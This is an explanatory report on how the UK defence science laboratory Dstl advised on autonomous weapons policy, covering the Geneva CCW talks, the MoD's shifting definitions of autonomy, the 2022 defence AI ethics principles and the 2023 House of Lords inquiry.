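# Dstl's scientific advice on UK autonomous weapons policy and responsible defence AI

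## Dstl's scientists and the UK position in Geneva, 2013 to 2021

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the in-house science and technology body of the UK Ministry of Defence (MoD). Its staff advise the ministry on many subjects, including artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. In November 2013 governments agreed to discuss such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva, and the talks have continued since. Dstl scientists have sat on the British delegation. They advise, while ministers and their policy officials decide, and the public record is much fuller on the decisions than on the advice. The scientists' presence on the delegation is therefore good evidence that the UK wanted technical advice at the talks, but it does little to show what that advice was.

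### The laboratory

The government created Dstl on 1 July 2001, when it broke up and part-privatised an older research agency. Dstl ran as a trading fund, a public body funded by what it charges its customers, until it became an executive agency within the defence budget in April 2017 (Dstl, 2025). Its main customer is the MoD, but it also works for the Home Office and the rest of government.

*From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons* (2026) puts Dstl's staff at about 4,800, mostly scientists, engineers and analysts, at Porton Down in Wiltshire and Portsdown Hill in Hampshire. The public knows them best for identifying the nerve agent Novichok after the Salisbury attack of 2018. They also ran the UK's first military drone swarm trials, and Dstl's official page, *Defence Science and Technology Laboratory*, advertises a "find and strike" system that helps commanders coordinate surveillance,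 targeting and weapons. The people who advise on autonomy in weapons therefore work beside people who develop it, so they have knowledge an outside ethicist would lack but not an outsider's distance from the work.

In April 2025 Dstl joined the National Armaments Director Group, the part of the MoD that develops, buys and sustains equipment. The Ministry of Defence's *National Armaments Director Group* places Dstl in the innovation branch, next to UK Defence Innovation. Two months later the Strategic Defence Review proposed a new Defence Research and Evaluation organisation. In *Defence*, a ministerial answer to Parliament, Eagle (2025) said this body would come from "an evolution of Dstl and Defence Science and Technology" and might keep the Dstl name. Defence Science and Technology is the ministry's own science-policy staff. By September the new body's form was still undecided, and Pollard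 (2025), in another ministerial answer, also titled *Defence*, added that Dstl's status as an arm's-length body was under review.

Dstl remains an executive agency under its own name after the review. In April, Pollard (2026) announced in *MOD Arm's Length Bodies Reforms* that the ministry had closed one expert committee and reclassified two others, but Dstl was not among the bodies affected. In October, the MoD appointed Anthony Reeves, from the consultancy Deloitte, as the first Director General Innovation, in charge of the area that includes Dstl, according to EconoTimes' *UK Names Anthony Reeves to Lead National Armaments Innovation Area*.

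### The Convention and the law

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as incendiary devices and blinding lasers. Its member states held informal meetings on lethal autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. The Group is open to every member state, and the Red Cross, campaigners and academics also attend and speak.

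The CCW Group of Governmental Experts decides by consensus, so one government can stop a text by withholding agreement. The August 2018 session was due to end on 31 August. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, a disarmament group's archive, holds draft conclusions for 29, 30 and 31 August and a further text dated 1 September. The companion index, *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, shows the same delegations, including the British, speaking repeatedly as they went through the report. At that session Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument, but they did not get it.

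No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to them as it does to any weapon. An attacker must distinguish soldiers and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, including calling off a strike if the target turns out not to be military.

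These duties fall on people, and autonomy makes them harder to carry out. Suppose a commander launches a weapon that will circle for three hours and strike any vehicle matching a stored profile. The commander has to judge at launch whether a strike would be proportionate, without knowing where or when it will happen. A bus might stop next to the target vehicle in the second hour. To guard against this, a person must be watching and able to abort, the weapon must be designed to recognise the change, or the commander must have chosen an area and a time in which a bus was unlikely to come. Much of the Geneva argument is about which of these safeguards is enough.

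Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) also obliges states to determine, before a new weapon enters service, whether it could be used lawfully. Goldie told Parliament in *Autonomous Weapons* (2022) that serving military lawyers carry out these reviews in the UK. They work at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the MoD's in-house think tank, not at Dstl.

### Who went to Geneva

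The clearest evidence of Dstl's part in the talks is an attendance record. The UN's *List of participants* (2019), which covers that year's March and August sessions, lists ten people under the United Kingdom. Two of them, Alec Banks and David McNeish, have the title "Scientific Adviser, Defence Science and Technology Laboratory".

| Part of the delegation | People |
|---|---|
| UK mission in Geneva | Ambassador Aidan Liddle (head), Simon Cleobury, an attaché and an intern |
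| MoD arms control policy | Lieutenant Colonel David Walker (alternate head) |
| MoD doctrine centre, legal post | Lieutenant Colonel Michael Culver |
| Dstl | Alec Banks, David McNeish |
| MoD Defence Science and Technology | Ben Kelly, Daniel Spacie |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. Four of the ten people came from defence science, but only two of them came from the laboratory. The other two, Kelly and Spacie, held strategy and policy posts in the ministry's science staff. The record merges two sessions, so it does not show whether Banks and McNeish attended both.

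Like the UK, Canada and India each sent a scientist from their defence research agency, and Sweden sent three people from the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The American delegates listed are lawyers, policy advisers and analysts. The mandate that states agreed for the Group at the end of 2021 formalised the practice of bringing technical experts. It calls for "expertise on legal, military, and technological aspects", as quoted in the UK government's *Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) document* (2022).

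What Banks and McNeish did in Geneva is less clear. The title implies that they explained to diplomats what machines can and cannot do, and perhaps checked that drafts made technical sense, but this is inference. Reaching Critical Will's index for 2018 lists British interventions only by country, so it would not show whether a scientist spoke. It does label an American "technical presentation" in April and Swedish and American presentations of national experience in August, but no British entry has such a label.

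Delegates also heard technical advice from outside experts. Tony Gillespie of University College London spoke on the expert panels of 12 April and 27 August 2018, which reviewed military uses of the relevant technologies. The August panel also included a lawyer from the Red Cross, an officer who taught at West Point and a researcher from Tata Consultancy Services. Gillespie appeared there as an academic, and nothing said on the panel counts as a British or a Dstl position.

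### A definition out of step

In these years the UK opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons and said that it had no "fully autonomous" weapons and no intention of developing any. The Foreign Office told the *Guardian* in 2015 that it saw no need for a prohibition because humanitarian law already regulated the matter sufficiently. UNA-UK, the British association that supports the United Nations, repeatedly asked the government to back negotiations on a ban.

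The value of the second part depended on what "autonomous" meant. The MoD's doctrine on unmanned aircraft, reissued in 2017, distinguished automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system follows preset rules in response to its sensors, so anyone who knows the rules can predict the outcome. An autonomous system can understand "higher-level intent and direction". It uses this understanding and what it perceives to work out how to bring about the desired result, and it can choose a course of action without depending on human oversight.

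The circling weapon described earlier finds a vehicle, matches it to a profile and dives without a human confirming the strike. The doctrine classed it as automated because it compares sensor readings with a template and does not understand anyone's intent, though most people would call it autonomous. The promise not to develop autonomous weapons therefore did not cover it.

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the weapons review clause, made this its main complaint in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*. It called the definition "narrow and futuristic" and pointed out that, by the ministry's own account, such machines might never exist. It argued that the UK had pledged to give up weapons it could not have, and had left weapons that were nearly ready out of the discussion.

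The ministry also promised that people would stay in control of its weapons, whatever their label. IBTimes UK's *Britain's military will ensure drones are always under human control* reported the 2017 doctrine. The circling weapon was therefore subject to some restraint, but the promise was national policy, which a later government could drop, and it did not specify how much control was enough.

The UN summary of the April 2018 discussions in Geneva records a different view from other delegations, that autonomy can be present in some parts of the targeting cycle and absent from others. A machine that is only semi-autonomous overall may be highly autonomous in its "critical functions", while a highly autonomous one may have no autonomy in them. On this view, whether a human or a computer picks the target and applies the force matters much more than how sophisticated the machine is. The Campaign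 to Stop Killer Robots (2018) asked for a definition along these lines in its briefing for the April session, covering systems that identify, select and attack targets without meaningful human control.

In its April 2018 report, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence judged the British definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. It was concerned that a country using a key word in its own sense cannot take a full part in the debate and makes a common definition harder to agree on. It asked the government to bring the wording into line with other countries' by the end of the year. The government replied in June that the MoD had no plans to change the definition.

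The ministry's own thinkers were by then less rigid. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) noted "some welcome flexibility" in a new MoD concept note on human-machine teams, and said it was probably the result of pressure from the committee and civil society. Dstl has no documented role in these events. The doctrine centre publishes the MoD's joint doctrine, and any comments Dstl's scientists made on the 2017 definition were not public.

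### Control spread over a weapon's life

In August 2018 the UK gave the Group a working paper, "Human Machine Touchpoints", whose subtitle described it as a British perspective on human control over "weapon development and targeting cycles". The paper moved the discussion away from definitions. States that could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was might still agree on the points at which people should have some control over any weapon.

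The word was not a British coinage. Campaigners had used "touchpoints" in their March briefing, for the places where human control "can be enacted and ensured". The British contribution was to set two sequences side by side. One is the development cycle, which takes a weapon from a requirement through design and testing into service. The other is the targeting cycle, which military staff go through each time they choose an objective, pick a means of attacking it, strike, and assess the result. The Group's report for 2018 has a similar chain of six touchpoints:

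- political direction before development starts
- research and development
- testing, evaluation and certification
- deployment, training, and command and control
- use and abort
- assessment after use

States submit working papers in Geneva in their own names, and Reaching Critical Will's archive lists this one as a submission by the United Kingdom, with no department or author, so crediting it to Dstl would be guesswork. One of the two 2019 delegates later helped write a Dstl paper on the same idea, Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a 2024 contribution to a NATO research meeting. Boardman and McNeish warn that their paper is an overview of MoD-sponsored research and should not be taken as the ministry's view. With that caveat, it is the best available guide to how a Dstl adviser in Geneva came to reason about control.

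Boardman and McNeish reproduce a diagram from the Geneva talks, nicknamed the "sunrise", that arranges touchpoints in three layers. The inner layer shows six stages of a weapon's life. The middle layer gives examples of what people do at each stage, and the outer layer shows wider influences such as regulation and standards. The diagram is meant to show that many people have some control over a weapon, at different times and in different degrees. Officials who write the requirements can insist on an abort function. Engineers choose the training data and design the screen that shows the operator what the system is doing. Testers and lawyers can refuse to approve the weapon, and commanders then decide where, when and for how long anyone may use it.

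Boardman and McNeish look so far back from the moment of attack because real-time supervision can fail. An enemy may jam the link, a system defending a ship against missiles may have to respond faster than a person can, or one operator may have more machines to watch than anyone could follow. In such cases, they write, control exercised beforehand or indirectly may be the only feasible kind, such as limits on area and duration, pre-set responses to particular situations, and criteria for shutting the system down. They add that this places a heavier burden on the earlier stages, because planners must foresee the legal and moral contingencies that a supervisor would otherwise deal with as they came up.

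They do not treat the presence of a human as enough in itself. From earlier NATO work they take six dimensions of control, each a matter of degree:

- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
- the ability to change the system's behaviour, live or in advance
- time to decide
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system
- the ability to predict what the system will do

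An operator with two seconds to approve a target proposed by the machine scores badly on nearly all of these criteria, even though a human is formally "in the loop". Delegates in Geneva now call this nominal human control. The operator risks taking the blame for an outcome they could not have affected.

The UK produced a second working paper in 2020, on the human role in autonomous warfare. Campaigners responded in a letter to a minister, which Article 36 published. They welcomed the paper and agreed that "assigning responsibility and preserving dignity" were key reasons for keeping humans in control of force. But they worried that control as the UK described it might "disproportionally focus on the early stages" of research and development, and they wanted more attention to how people would keep control in operations.

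The touchpoints approach need not have that fault, since the British title included targeting from the start, but the letter did identify a weakness in it. Everyone in Geneva could accept that good design and honest testing help a commander to stay in control. They disagreed about whether design and testing can replace a commander's judgement about a particular attack. If they can, a weapon that chooses its own targets hours after launch may be acceptable, provided that people have set its limits well enough in advance; otherwise it remains suspect however carefully its makers have tested it. A list of touchpoints does not settle this, because it shows where people can exercise control but sets no minimum for any stage. In 2022 the MoD took the more permissive position, adopting a test that limits set in advance can satisfy.

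## The 2022 ethical principles and the new test for autonomous weapons

On 15 June 2022 the Ministry of Defence (MoD) published a Defence AI Strategy and a policy paper on using AI responsibly, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The paper sets out five ethical principles for every use of AI in defence, and its Annex C gives a new British position on autonomous weapons. Outside experts argued over drafts of the principles for more than a year, but the MoD's ethics panel had no part in the weapons position.

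### Writing the principles

The MoD developed the principles with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body that promoted trustworthy uses of data and AI. They consulted more than 100 experts over 18 months. CDEI wrote in *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) that it wanted to hear from critics of defence as well as insiders. In some of its workshops, academics, company staff and officials invented scenarios for military AI and then discussed how a government should respond. The MoD and CDEI also interviewed experts and frontline personnel, and tested the principles on hypothetical defence projects and on the stages of a typical AI system's life. The MoD describes these tests in a footnote that gives no results, so readers cannot tell which cases caused problems or what the drafters changed in response.

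The MoD's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts and officials, first met on 1 March 2021. The ministry's Defence AI and Autonomy Unit had already drafted five principles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021), the draft began with "Humanity" and "Accountability". Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher at Oxford, thought "Humanity" was too uncontroversial to be useful. Richard Moyes, who runs the campaign group Article 36, agreed that it was a problem and that it overlapped with humanitarian law. Taddeo also objected that the draft confused accountability with responsibility.

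Members suggested making meaningful control a separate principle. Merel Ekelhof, then on exchange at the US Defense Department's AI centre, supported this but doubted that control was relevant outside weapons, since people already delegate so much to other tools.

The published principles begin with "Human-Centricity" and "Responsibility", which fits the objections. Control became part of Responsibility rather than a separate principle. After a second meeting that month, officials agreed to produce another draft, according to further Ministry of Defence minutes (2021). The ministry's later statement that the panel's expertise "underpinned" the principles is therefore fair, at least for their wording.

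### What the principles demand of a project

The principles are policy and leave existing legal duties as they were. Suppose a team is building software that picks out military vehicles in drone footage. The five principles would require the following:

- Human-centricity: the team assesses the effects on everyone involved, including the people the software may help to target, over the system's whole life. It must make those effects as positive as possible "while taking account of military necessity".
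- Responsibility: identified people answer for each part of the system from development to disposal, and the team sets out how humans control it and where that control ends.
- Understanding: operators know what the software is for, where they should not use it and how it fails. If the model is too opaque to explain, the MoD must still be able to audit either the model or its outputs.
- Bias and harm mitigation: the team looks for unintended harms and reduces them where it can. A model trained on desert footage might, for example, mistake tractors for military vehicles once it is moved to Europe.
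- Reliability: the software performs within set limits, the team keeps testing it against them, and it is secure against attack.

Much of this is a duty to assess and mitigate, qualified by words such as "appropriately" and "wherever possible". The firmest rule comes under Responsibility. Nobody may deploy a system without clear lines of responsibility, and the official who takes on the risk should refuse the system unless satisfied that they can control it in proportion to the risk. The CDEI's summary has a stricter version of Reliability, which also requires systems to be demonstrably "safe" and regularly audited. The MoD left "safe" out of the principle and dealt with safety in a separate chapter.

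According to the Ministry of Defence's minutes for September 2023, the CDEI tested the principles in workshops with three project teams, one of which was trying to predict the redeployment of service personnel. Existing procedures already covered some principles well, but others needed specific attention, and the CDEI recommended more guidance on when and how to consider ethics during development. In King's College London's *King's academic advises government on the ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), David Whetham, a military ethicist on the panel, had called the principles "a good foundation" but saw "much work to do" in putting them into practice. In November 2024, a directive called JSP 936 set out detailed requirements for projects.

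### The panel's membership and limits

The Ministry of Defence (2020) drew up the panel's terms of reference a year before the first meeting. Under these terms, the panel had no power to make decisions, and external members could not disclose its discussions. The ministry did not intend to publish the minutes.

The policy lists fifteen members. Laurence Lee, the MoD's Second Permanent Secretary, was the chair, and four others came from the ministry or the armed forces, including the Chief Scientific Adviser, Angela McLean. Five of the ten outsiders were academics in ethics, law or computing. The outsiders also included Nick Colosimo of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems and Moyes, who campaigns for limits on weapons.

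In Annex B of the policy, the MoD states that the panel "has not been involved in the creation of policy" on lethal autonomous weapons or AI safety, so the panel's existence is not evidence that outside ethicists approved the British position on such weapons. However, an official told its first meeting that the ethics work was linked to the Geneva talks, and the drafters asked whether their language about "context-specific levels of human control" weakened the principle of accountability. Members therefore commented on an idea much like the central one in Annex C, but as part of a general text about AI.

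Taddeo told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that the panel had so far only received drafts and given feedback, according to Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023). Drone Wars UK, which campaigns on military drones, had obtained the panel's early minutes through a freedom of information request. They showed that the panel did not meet between July 2022 and April 2023. The MoD has since published minutes routinely. The group's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) reported that the MoD had replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group.

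### Where Dstl comes in

Under the 2022 policy, the Second Permanent Secretary is responsible for AI policy, including the ethical framework. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit helps develop the policy, and the ethics panel advises on it. The Chief Scientific Adviser and the Chief Information Officer provide scientific and technical advice, and Dstl and the ministry's own science staff support the Chief Scientific Adviser. Dstl therefore has a formal role, but its advice reaches the Second Permanent Secretary through the Chief Scientific Adviser, who may combine it with other advice or leave it out.

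No Dstl employee appears in the panel's 2022 membership or on the attendance list of its first meeting. But the Ministry of Defence's minutes for September 2024 list a senior AI scientist and a human-factors specialist from Dstl, and those for February 2025 list Steven Meers, a technical strategy leader at Dstl.

Taddeo is a more visible link. The MoD's 2022 list describes her as "Dstl Ethics Fellow" at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The MoD's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) still described her that way in December 2025. The fellowship funds academic research, and its holder speaks as an academic, not for Dstl.

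David McNeish, one of Dstl's two advisers in Geneva in 2019, wrote a paper on defence AI ethics with Taddeo and two others. It was published as a journal article (Taddeo 2021), which listed Dstl among the affiliations, and as a book chapter, *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence* (2022). The paper distinguishes between AI used for support, AI used against an adversary without physical force, and AI used to apply physical force. Moral responsibility for an AI system's actions is hard to assign in all three cases, and the problem is most serious when the system applies force. The journal article came out in October 2021, after the panel had seen two drafts of the MoD's principles and eight months before the final text, so either the paper or the principles could have influenced the other.

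In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) compared twelve definitions from states and international organisations. Like Article 36, they criticised the old British definition for describing machines that do not exist.

Their own definition depends on what happens inside the machine. A landmine is automatic because it only reacts to a trigger. A system is autonomous if it can change its internal state, such as the configuration of a neural network, without another agent's direct intervention. It is an autonomous weapon if it also exists to apply physical force and can identify, select or attack a target on its own. It may also be able to learn, meaning it can change the rules by which its state changes. The definition leaves out human control because people can control an autonomous machine by deciding where to send it and which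 tasks to give it.

The MoD did not adopt this definition. Annex C describes autonomy as deciding and acting "to accomplish desired goals, within defined parameters", which is almost the same wording as NATO's glossary. Taddeo and Blanchard thought the NATO wording too generic, partly because it does not specify whether the goals are political, strategic or tactical. Their paper came out in August 2022, two months after the policy, though officials may have seen the argument earlier.

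Later work from the fellowship dealt with putting principles into practice. In *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) examined American and Australian military guidance and found that it left difficult ethical choices to project staff who might lack the expertise to make them. They also warned against auditing with numbers alone, because a system can meet every numerical target while a conflict between two principles goes unnoticed. The paper lists the Dstl fellowship and Dstl's Artificial Intelligence Programme in its funding statement, and carries a disclaimer that readers should not assume it reflects current or future MoD policy. Their companion paper, *From AI ethics principles to practices* (2024), proposed that an independent ethics board should interpret the principles for each system.

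The MoD heard about this research in April 2023, when Taddeo presented the panel with a method for interpreting AI principles. The minutes describe the work as "commissioned by Dstl" to underpin the ministry's policy making. This is the clearest documented case of research commissioned by Dstl reaching a discussion of AI ethics policy. The ministry redacted most of the presentation, and no published document shows that the work changed a policy. The researchers had an independent board in mind, but an MoD official chaired this panel.

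### Annex C and "context-appropriate human involvement"

In Annex C, the MoD judges autonomous weapons by how people are involved, rather than by the doctrine's requirement that an autonomous system understand intent. It considers a weapon unacceptable if it identifies, selects and attacks targets "without context-appropriate human involvement", and it promises that the UK will not develop "fully autonomous" weapons. The main text allows people either to supervise a weapon in real time or to control it by setting its operational parameters beforehand. The MoD decides which is appropriate for each weapon and promises to do so as systematically as it conducts its legal reviews.

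A 2019 conference paper by Boardman and Butcher is a possible forerunner of the wording. Boardman later wrote Dstl's paper on control across the lifecycle with McNeish. According to Taddeo and Blanchard, the 2019 paper argued that control should be "appropriate" as well as meaningful, so that human involvement stays significant without impairing the system's performance. Annex C combines much the same ideas. This suggests that Dstl's research influenced the test, but no public document links the phrase to that research, and officials or allies could have arrived at it separately.

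### A ship under missile attack

The MoD gives a ship's defence against hypersonic missiles as an example of a weapon that must act too quickly for live human supervision. These missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound, or about 1.7 kilometres a second. If the ship's radar first detects one 25 kilometres away, about 15 seconds remain before impact. In that time the system must identify the missile and launch an interceptor, and the interceptor must reach it. The MoD argues that requiring live supervision here could be "an unnecessary and inappropriate constraint on operational performance". The crew can still exercise control beforehand, for example by switching the system on only when they expect an attack and restricting it to objects approaching faster than any airliner can fly.

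Under the 2017 doctrine, this system is automated because it compares radar tracks with a profile and does not understand anyone's intentions, so the old promise not to build autonomous weapons does not cover it. The 2022 test applies because the system selects and attacks targets, and the system passes if the limits the crew sets suit the situation. The same equipment might fail if a crew left it running with loose limits near a busy airport.

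In March 2023 the UK joined the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea in submitting *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) to the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva. The draft articles define autonomous weapons differently, by function, as systems that can "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" without further human input once someone has switched them on. The ship's defence meets every part of this definition except perhaps "lethal", because an incoming missile has nobody on board. The system is an autonomous weapon if "lethal" covers any force capable of killing, since its interceptor could bring down a crewed aircraft by mistake, but not if the word covers only force directed at people. Elizabeth Minor of Article 36, in her *Written Evidence (AIW0017)* to the Lords, wanted the word removed because death is a possible outcome of using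 any weapon, not a characteristic of certain weapons.

A weapon can meet the draft articles' definition of an autonomous weapon and still be legal. The articles rule out weapons designed to attack civilians, to cause civilian harm that is invariably excessive, or to carry out attacks for which commanders and operators would not be responsible. Developers of other systems should test them rigorously, review their legality and consider limits on targets, duration and area. Under the last article, the text creates no new legal obligations.

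The circling weapon described earlier, which loiters for three hours and strikes any vehicle that matches a profile, is a harder case.

| Test | Ship's missile defence | Circling weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 doctrine: is it autonomous? | No | No |
| 2022 policy: is it acceptable? | Yes, with suitable limits | Unclear, as the policy sets no maximum time or area |
| 2023 draft articles: is it autonomous? | Yes, if "lethal" is read broadly | Yes |

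The MoD chose an example that few would dispute. The ship's system is defensive, its targets are easy to tell from civilian traffic, and it has only seconds between detecting a target and firing. The example shows that live supervision cannot be a requirement for every weapon, but it is little help in judging a weapon that encounters its target hours after anyone last considered the attack, over a road that civilians also use.

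### The case for more detail

The UK Stop Killer Robots campaign made a similar complaint within days of publication, in *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, published by Article 36. The campaign welcomed the end of the "sci-fi-esque" definition and the acceptance that ethics as well as law should determine what is acceptable. But it thought that the new phrase "could mean almost anything", and that the military was in effect telling the public to leave the matter to it. It criticised the lack of any mention of limits on how long and over what area a weapon may operate, or of the operator's need to know what will trigger it. It also saw little leadership in a government that opposed a new treaty while most states in the Geneva talks wanted one.

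The MoD left the standard open partly because a minute without supervision may be harmless at sea but reckless in a city, so a single rule would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. The ministry also expected technical definitions to go out of date, and thought limits imposed at the design stage risked being "arbitrary". It preferred to let teams explore ambitious ideas and to reject those they could not make safe and responsible. It also denied that greater autonomy always makes a weapon more capable, and made human-machine teams its default.

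This is a good argument against a fixed number of minutes or square kilometres, but it does not explain why the policy left out the factors. The 2023 draft articles name several, including target types, duration and geographical scope, without setting figures. The UK was therefore willing to be more specific in Geneva nine months after it published the policy. It submitted the articles again in 2024 with nine other states, as Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* shows.

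Other questions do not depend on context in the same way, because a government could answer them without knowing which weapon it will buy next. Minor asked whether the UK would accept a weapon that uses biometrics to identify people as targets, or one whose target profile can change after activation without a person certifying the change. Neither the 2022 policy nor the draft articles answer these questions.

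## The Lords inquiry of 2023 and the campaigners' case

Minor put her questions to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee. The Lords set up the committee on 31 January 2023 for a single inquiry, according to Computer Weekly. The idea came from Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords' 2018 committee on AI. Lord Lisvane, a former Clerk of the House of Commons, chaired the new committee, and its members included a former defence secretary, Lord Browne, and a former head of the armed forces, Lord Houghton. Drone Wars' *Proceed with caution* (2023) records that the committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions.

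The committee published its report, also called *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. It supported the use of AI in defence, but its summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), concluded that "aspiration has not lived up to reality" when it came to the ministry's promise to be "ambitious, safe, responsible".

### Dstl in the evidence

The committee directed its criticism at the ministry. None of its 36 conclusions and recommendations names Dstl, and neither does the UK Government's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), which reprints them all.

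The ministry's witnesses on 7 September 2023 were James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes of Strategic Command, and Paul Lincoln, the Second Permanent Secretary, who also chaired the ethics panel. None of them was a scientist. Dstl comes up once in the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), when Cartlidge praised it for organising AI Fest, an event that attracts small companies to defence work. Cartlidge also said of the Geneva talks, "We provide experts to the GGE", but did not name them or describe their advice. Copinger-Symes mentioned "our own scientists" among the people who brief senior leaders on technology about every six weeks. No member asked who advised the ministry on the science of autonomous weapons.

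The Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024. Hansard (2024), the official record, records only one mention of Dstl by name, by Lord Stevens, who called it "excellent" and wanted more investment in it. The inquiry therefore adds very little to the record of Dstl's advice, though it shows in some detail how the ministry defended the policy.

### The recommendations and the reply

The government responded in February 2024. It accepted much of the report by describing what it already did, and rejected most of the proposals that would have required new commitments.

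| The committee asked for | The government's reply |
|---|---|
| An operational definition of autonomous weapons | Declined |
| Human control at every stage of a weapon's life | Accepted, as existing policy |
| Standards for testing | Agreed on rigorous testing; promised to review existing standards |
| A swift international instrument | Existing law is sufficient; talks should continue in Geneva |
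| A ban on AI in nuclear command | No commitment to a ban; restated human political control |
| Publication of the ethics panel's papers | Accepted for minutes, membership and terms of reference |
| A wider remit for the panel | Already within its remit |
| Annual figures for AI spending | No commitment; looking for ways to give a better picture |
| Time and information for Parliament | Accepted in principle, as existing practice |

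The 2023 committee was the second Lords committee in five years to ask for a new definition of autonomous weapons. It proposed to call a weapon "fully" autonomous if, once switched on, it can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further input from an operator. "Partially" autonomous weapons would have some decision-making power in critical functions such as identification. The committee thought that the UK could not make sound policy, or take a full part in international talks, without a definition. Other states had found wording that did not depend on a particular technology.

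The UK government replied that people in the debate tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, which it called a "threat to UK Defence interests" at a time of war in Ukraine. It also objected that the proposed wording covered what a system might do but not the controls on it. A ban based on that wording could apply to a weapon whose users had disabled its autonomous functions.

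That justifies drafting a ban carefully, but it is a weak reason to have no definition. The UK had co-sponsored the draft articles of March 2023, which used almost the same words and ruled out only some of the weapons they defined.

The Royal Navy's Phalanx gun can find and shoot down incoming missiles by itself once the crew has switched it on. Cartlidge said in evidence that it was not fully autonomous, because a commander decides when to use it. He said it would be fully autonomous only if it could "choose to come on and engage". Under the committee's wording, Phalanx probably would count as fully autonomous, and ministers could then no longer say that the UK has no such weapons. Cartlidge's usage keeps that statement true, but the statement then rules out only machines that nobody is proposing to build, as it did under the 2017 doctrine.

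**Human control.** The committee accepted that no single minimum level of control would suit every weapon, because the right amount depends on how transparent the system is, how well its operators are trained, and where and for how long they use it. It asked the government to build human control into every stage of a system's life, above all the selection and attack of targets. The government agreed, and said that people must consider "meaningful human control, exercised through context-appropriate human involvement" at every stage. It had adopted the campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control", but treated its own 2022 test of context-appropriate human involvement as the way to achieve it, so the two sides still disagreed about what the phrase required.

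Lord Fairfax tried to find the limits of the test with a hypothetical attack on the UK by thousands of small drones, in which a person releases a defensive swarm that then decides for itself how to fight them. He asked whether the decision to release the swarm would be enough to pass. Cartlidge replied that it was "arguably" compatible with the policy if the designers had set tight parameters for the swarm. Lincoln also referred to the design and the whole life cycle, but neither gave an example of a swarm that would fail the test.

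The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that in May Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at Southampton, had said it was irresponsible to ask people to make decisions alongside machines that decide in less than a second. People who rely on automation for long periods also grow complacent, and are unprepared when a dangerous situation arises. For such cases, Jurriaan van Diggelen, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, proposed "prior control", meaning that the operator tells the machine beforehand what to do in each event that might arise. Like the advance limits in Boardman and McNeish's paper, this depends on people foreseeing what might happen, including how the machine will respond. Van Diggelen would not let a machine make a moral decision that no human had planned for. By this standard, Fairfax's swarm might be acceptable over open sea, where little can happen that its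 operators did not foresee, but not over a town.

**Testing.** In the *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 30 March, Charles Ovink of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs said it was not clear that anyone had a proven way to test systems that adapt, because the same test may give different results each time and the battlefield will differ from the test site. Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at Glasgow who also advised the committee, said testers have to check the trained AI component against known answers and then check the larger system around it. Ramchurn's research programme had found existing methods unsuitable for AI that works alongside people, because those methods do not account for what the people will do.

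Lincoln said that the ministry's approach to AI was not novel, although the technology was. A new weapon would need trials, a legal weapons review and a safety case, which is a documented argument that it is safe to use. If a machine taught itself to do something substantially different, it would have to go through the review again. Copinger-Symes said that officials were considering how to assess such a weapon in the field, but added, "We are probably not there yet."

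Copinger-Symes also acknowledged that if most of the ministry's pictures of enemy tanks have a dark-green European background, the software may miss a tank in a desert. Engineers therefore add artificial images of other landscapes to the training data. When Browne pointed out that artificial images carry their own biases, the general agreed that nobody could eliminate bias entirely.

The committee asked for testing standards that covered data quality, transparency, resilience and how people and machines work together. It also wanted a threshold at which a weapon that learns would need a new legal review. The government said its processes were already "robust and effective" and that it would update them where necessary. It said a new review "would be appropriate" after a material change to a weapon, but did not say what counted as material.

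The committee wanted states to agree an international instrument, either a treaty or a non-binding text, that would set criteria for deciding which autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law and prohibit those that could not. The government thought humanitarian law already did this, and warned that hostile states would use a new instrument to restrain others while ignoring it themselves. The Earl of Minto, the defence minister who answered the April debate, said swift agreement would be "a gift to our adversaries".

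States that break rules are a problem for every arms treaty, but the UK has still joined some. The Earl of Erroll mentioned the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which binds the UK although several major military powers, including an ally, have not joined. Erroll supported that ban but feared that the law would hamper the countries that obey it. The government's argument is stronger against a treaty that would ban a weapon the UK needs than against one that would codify limits the UK says it already observes.

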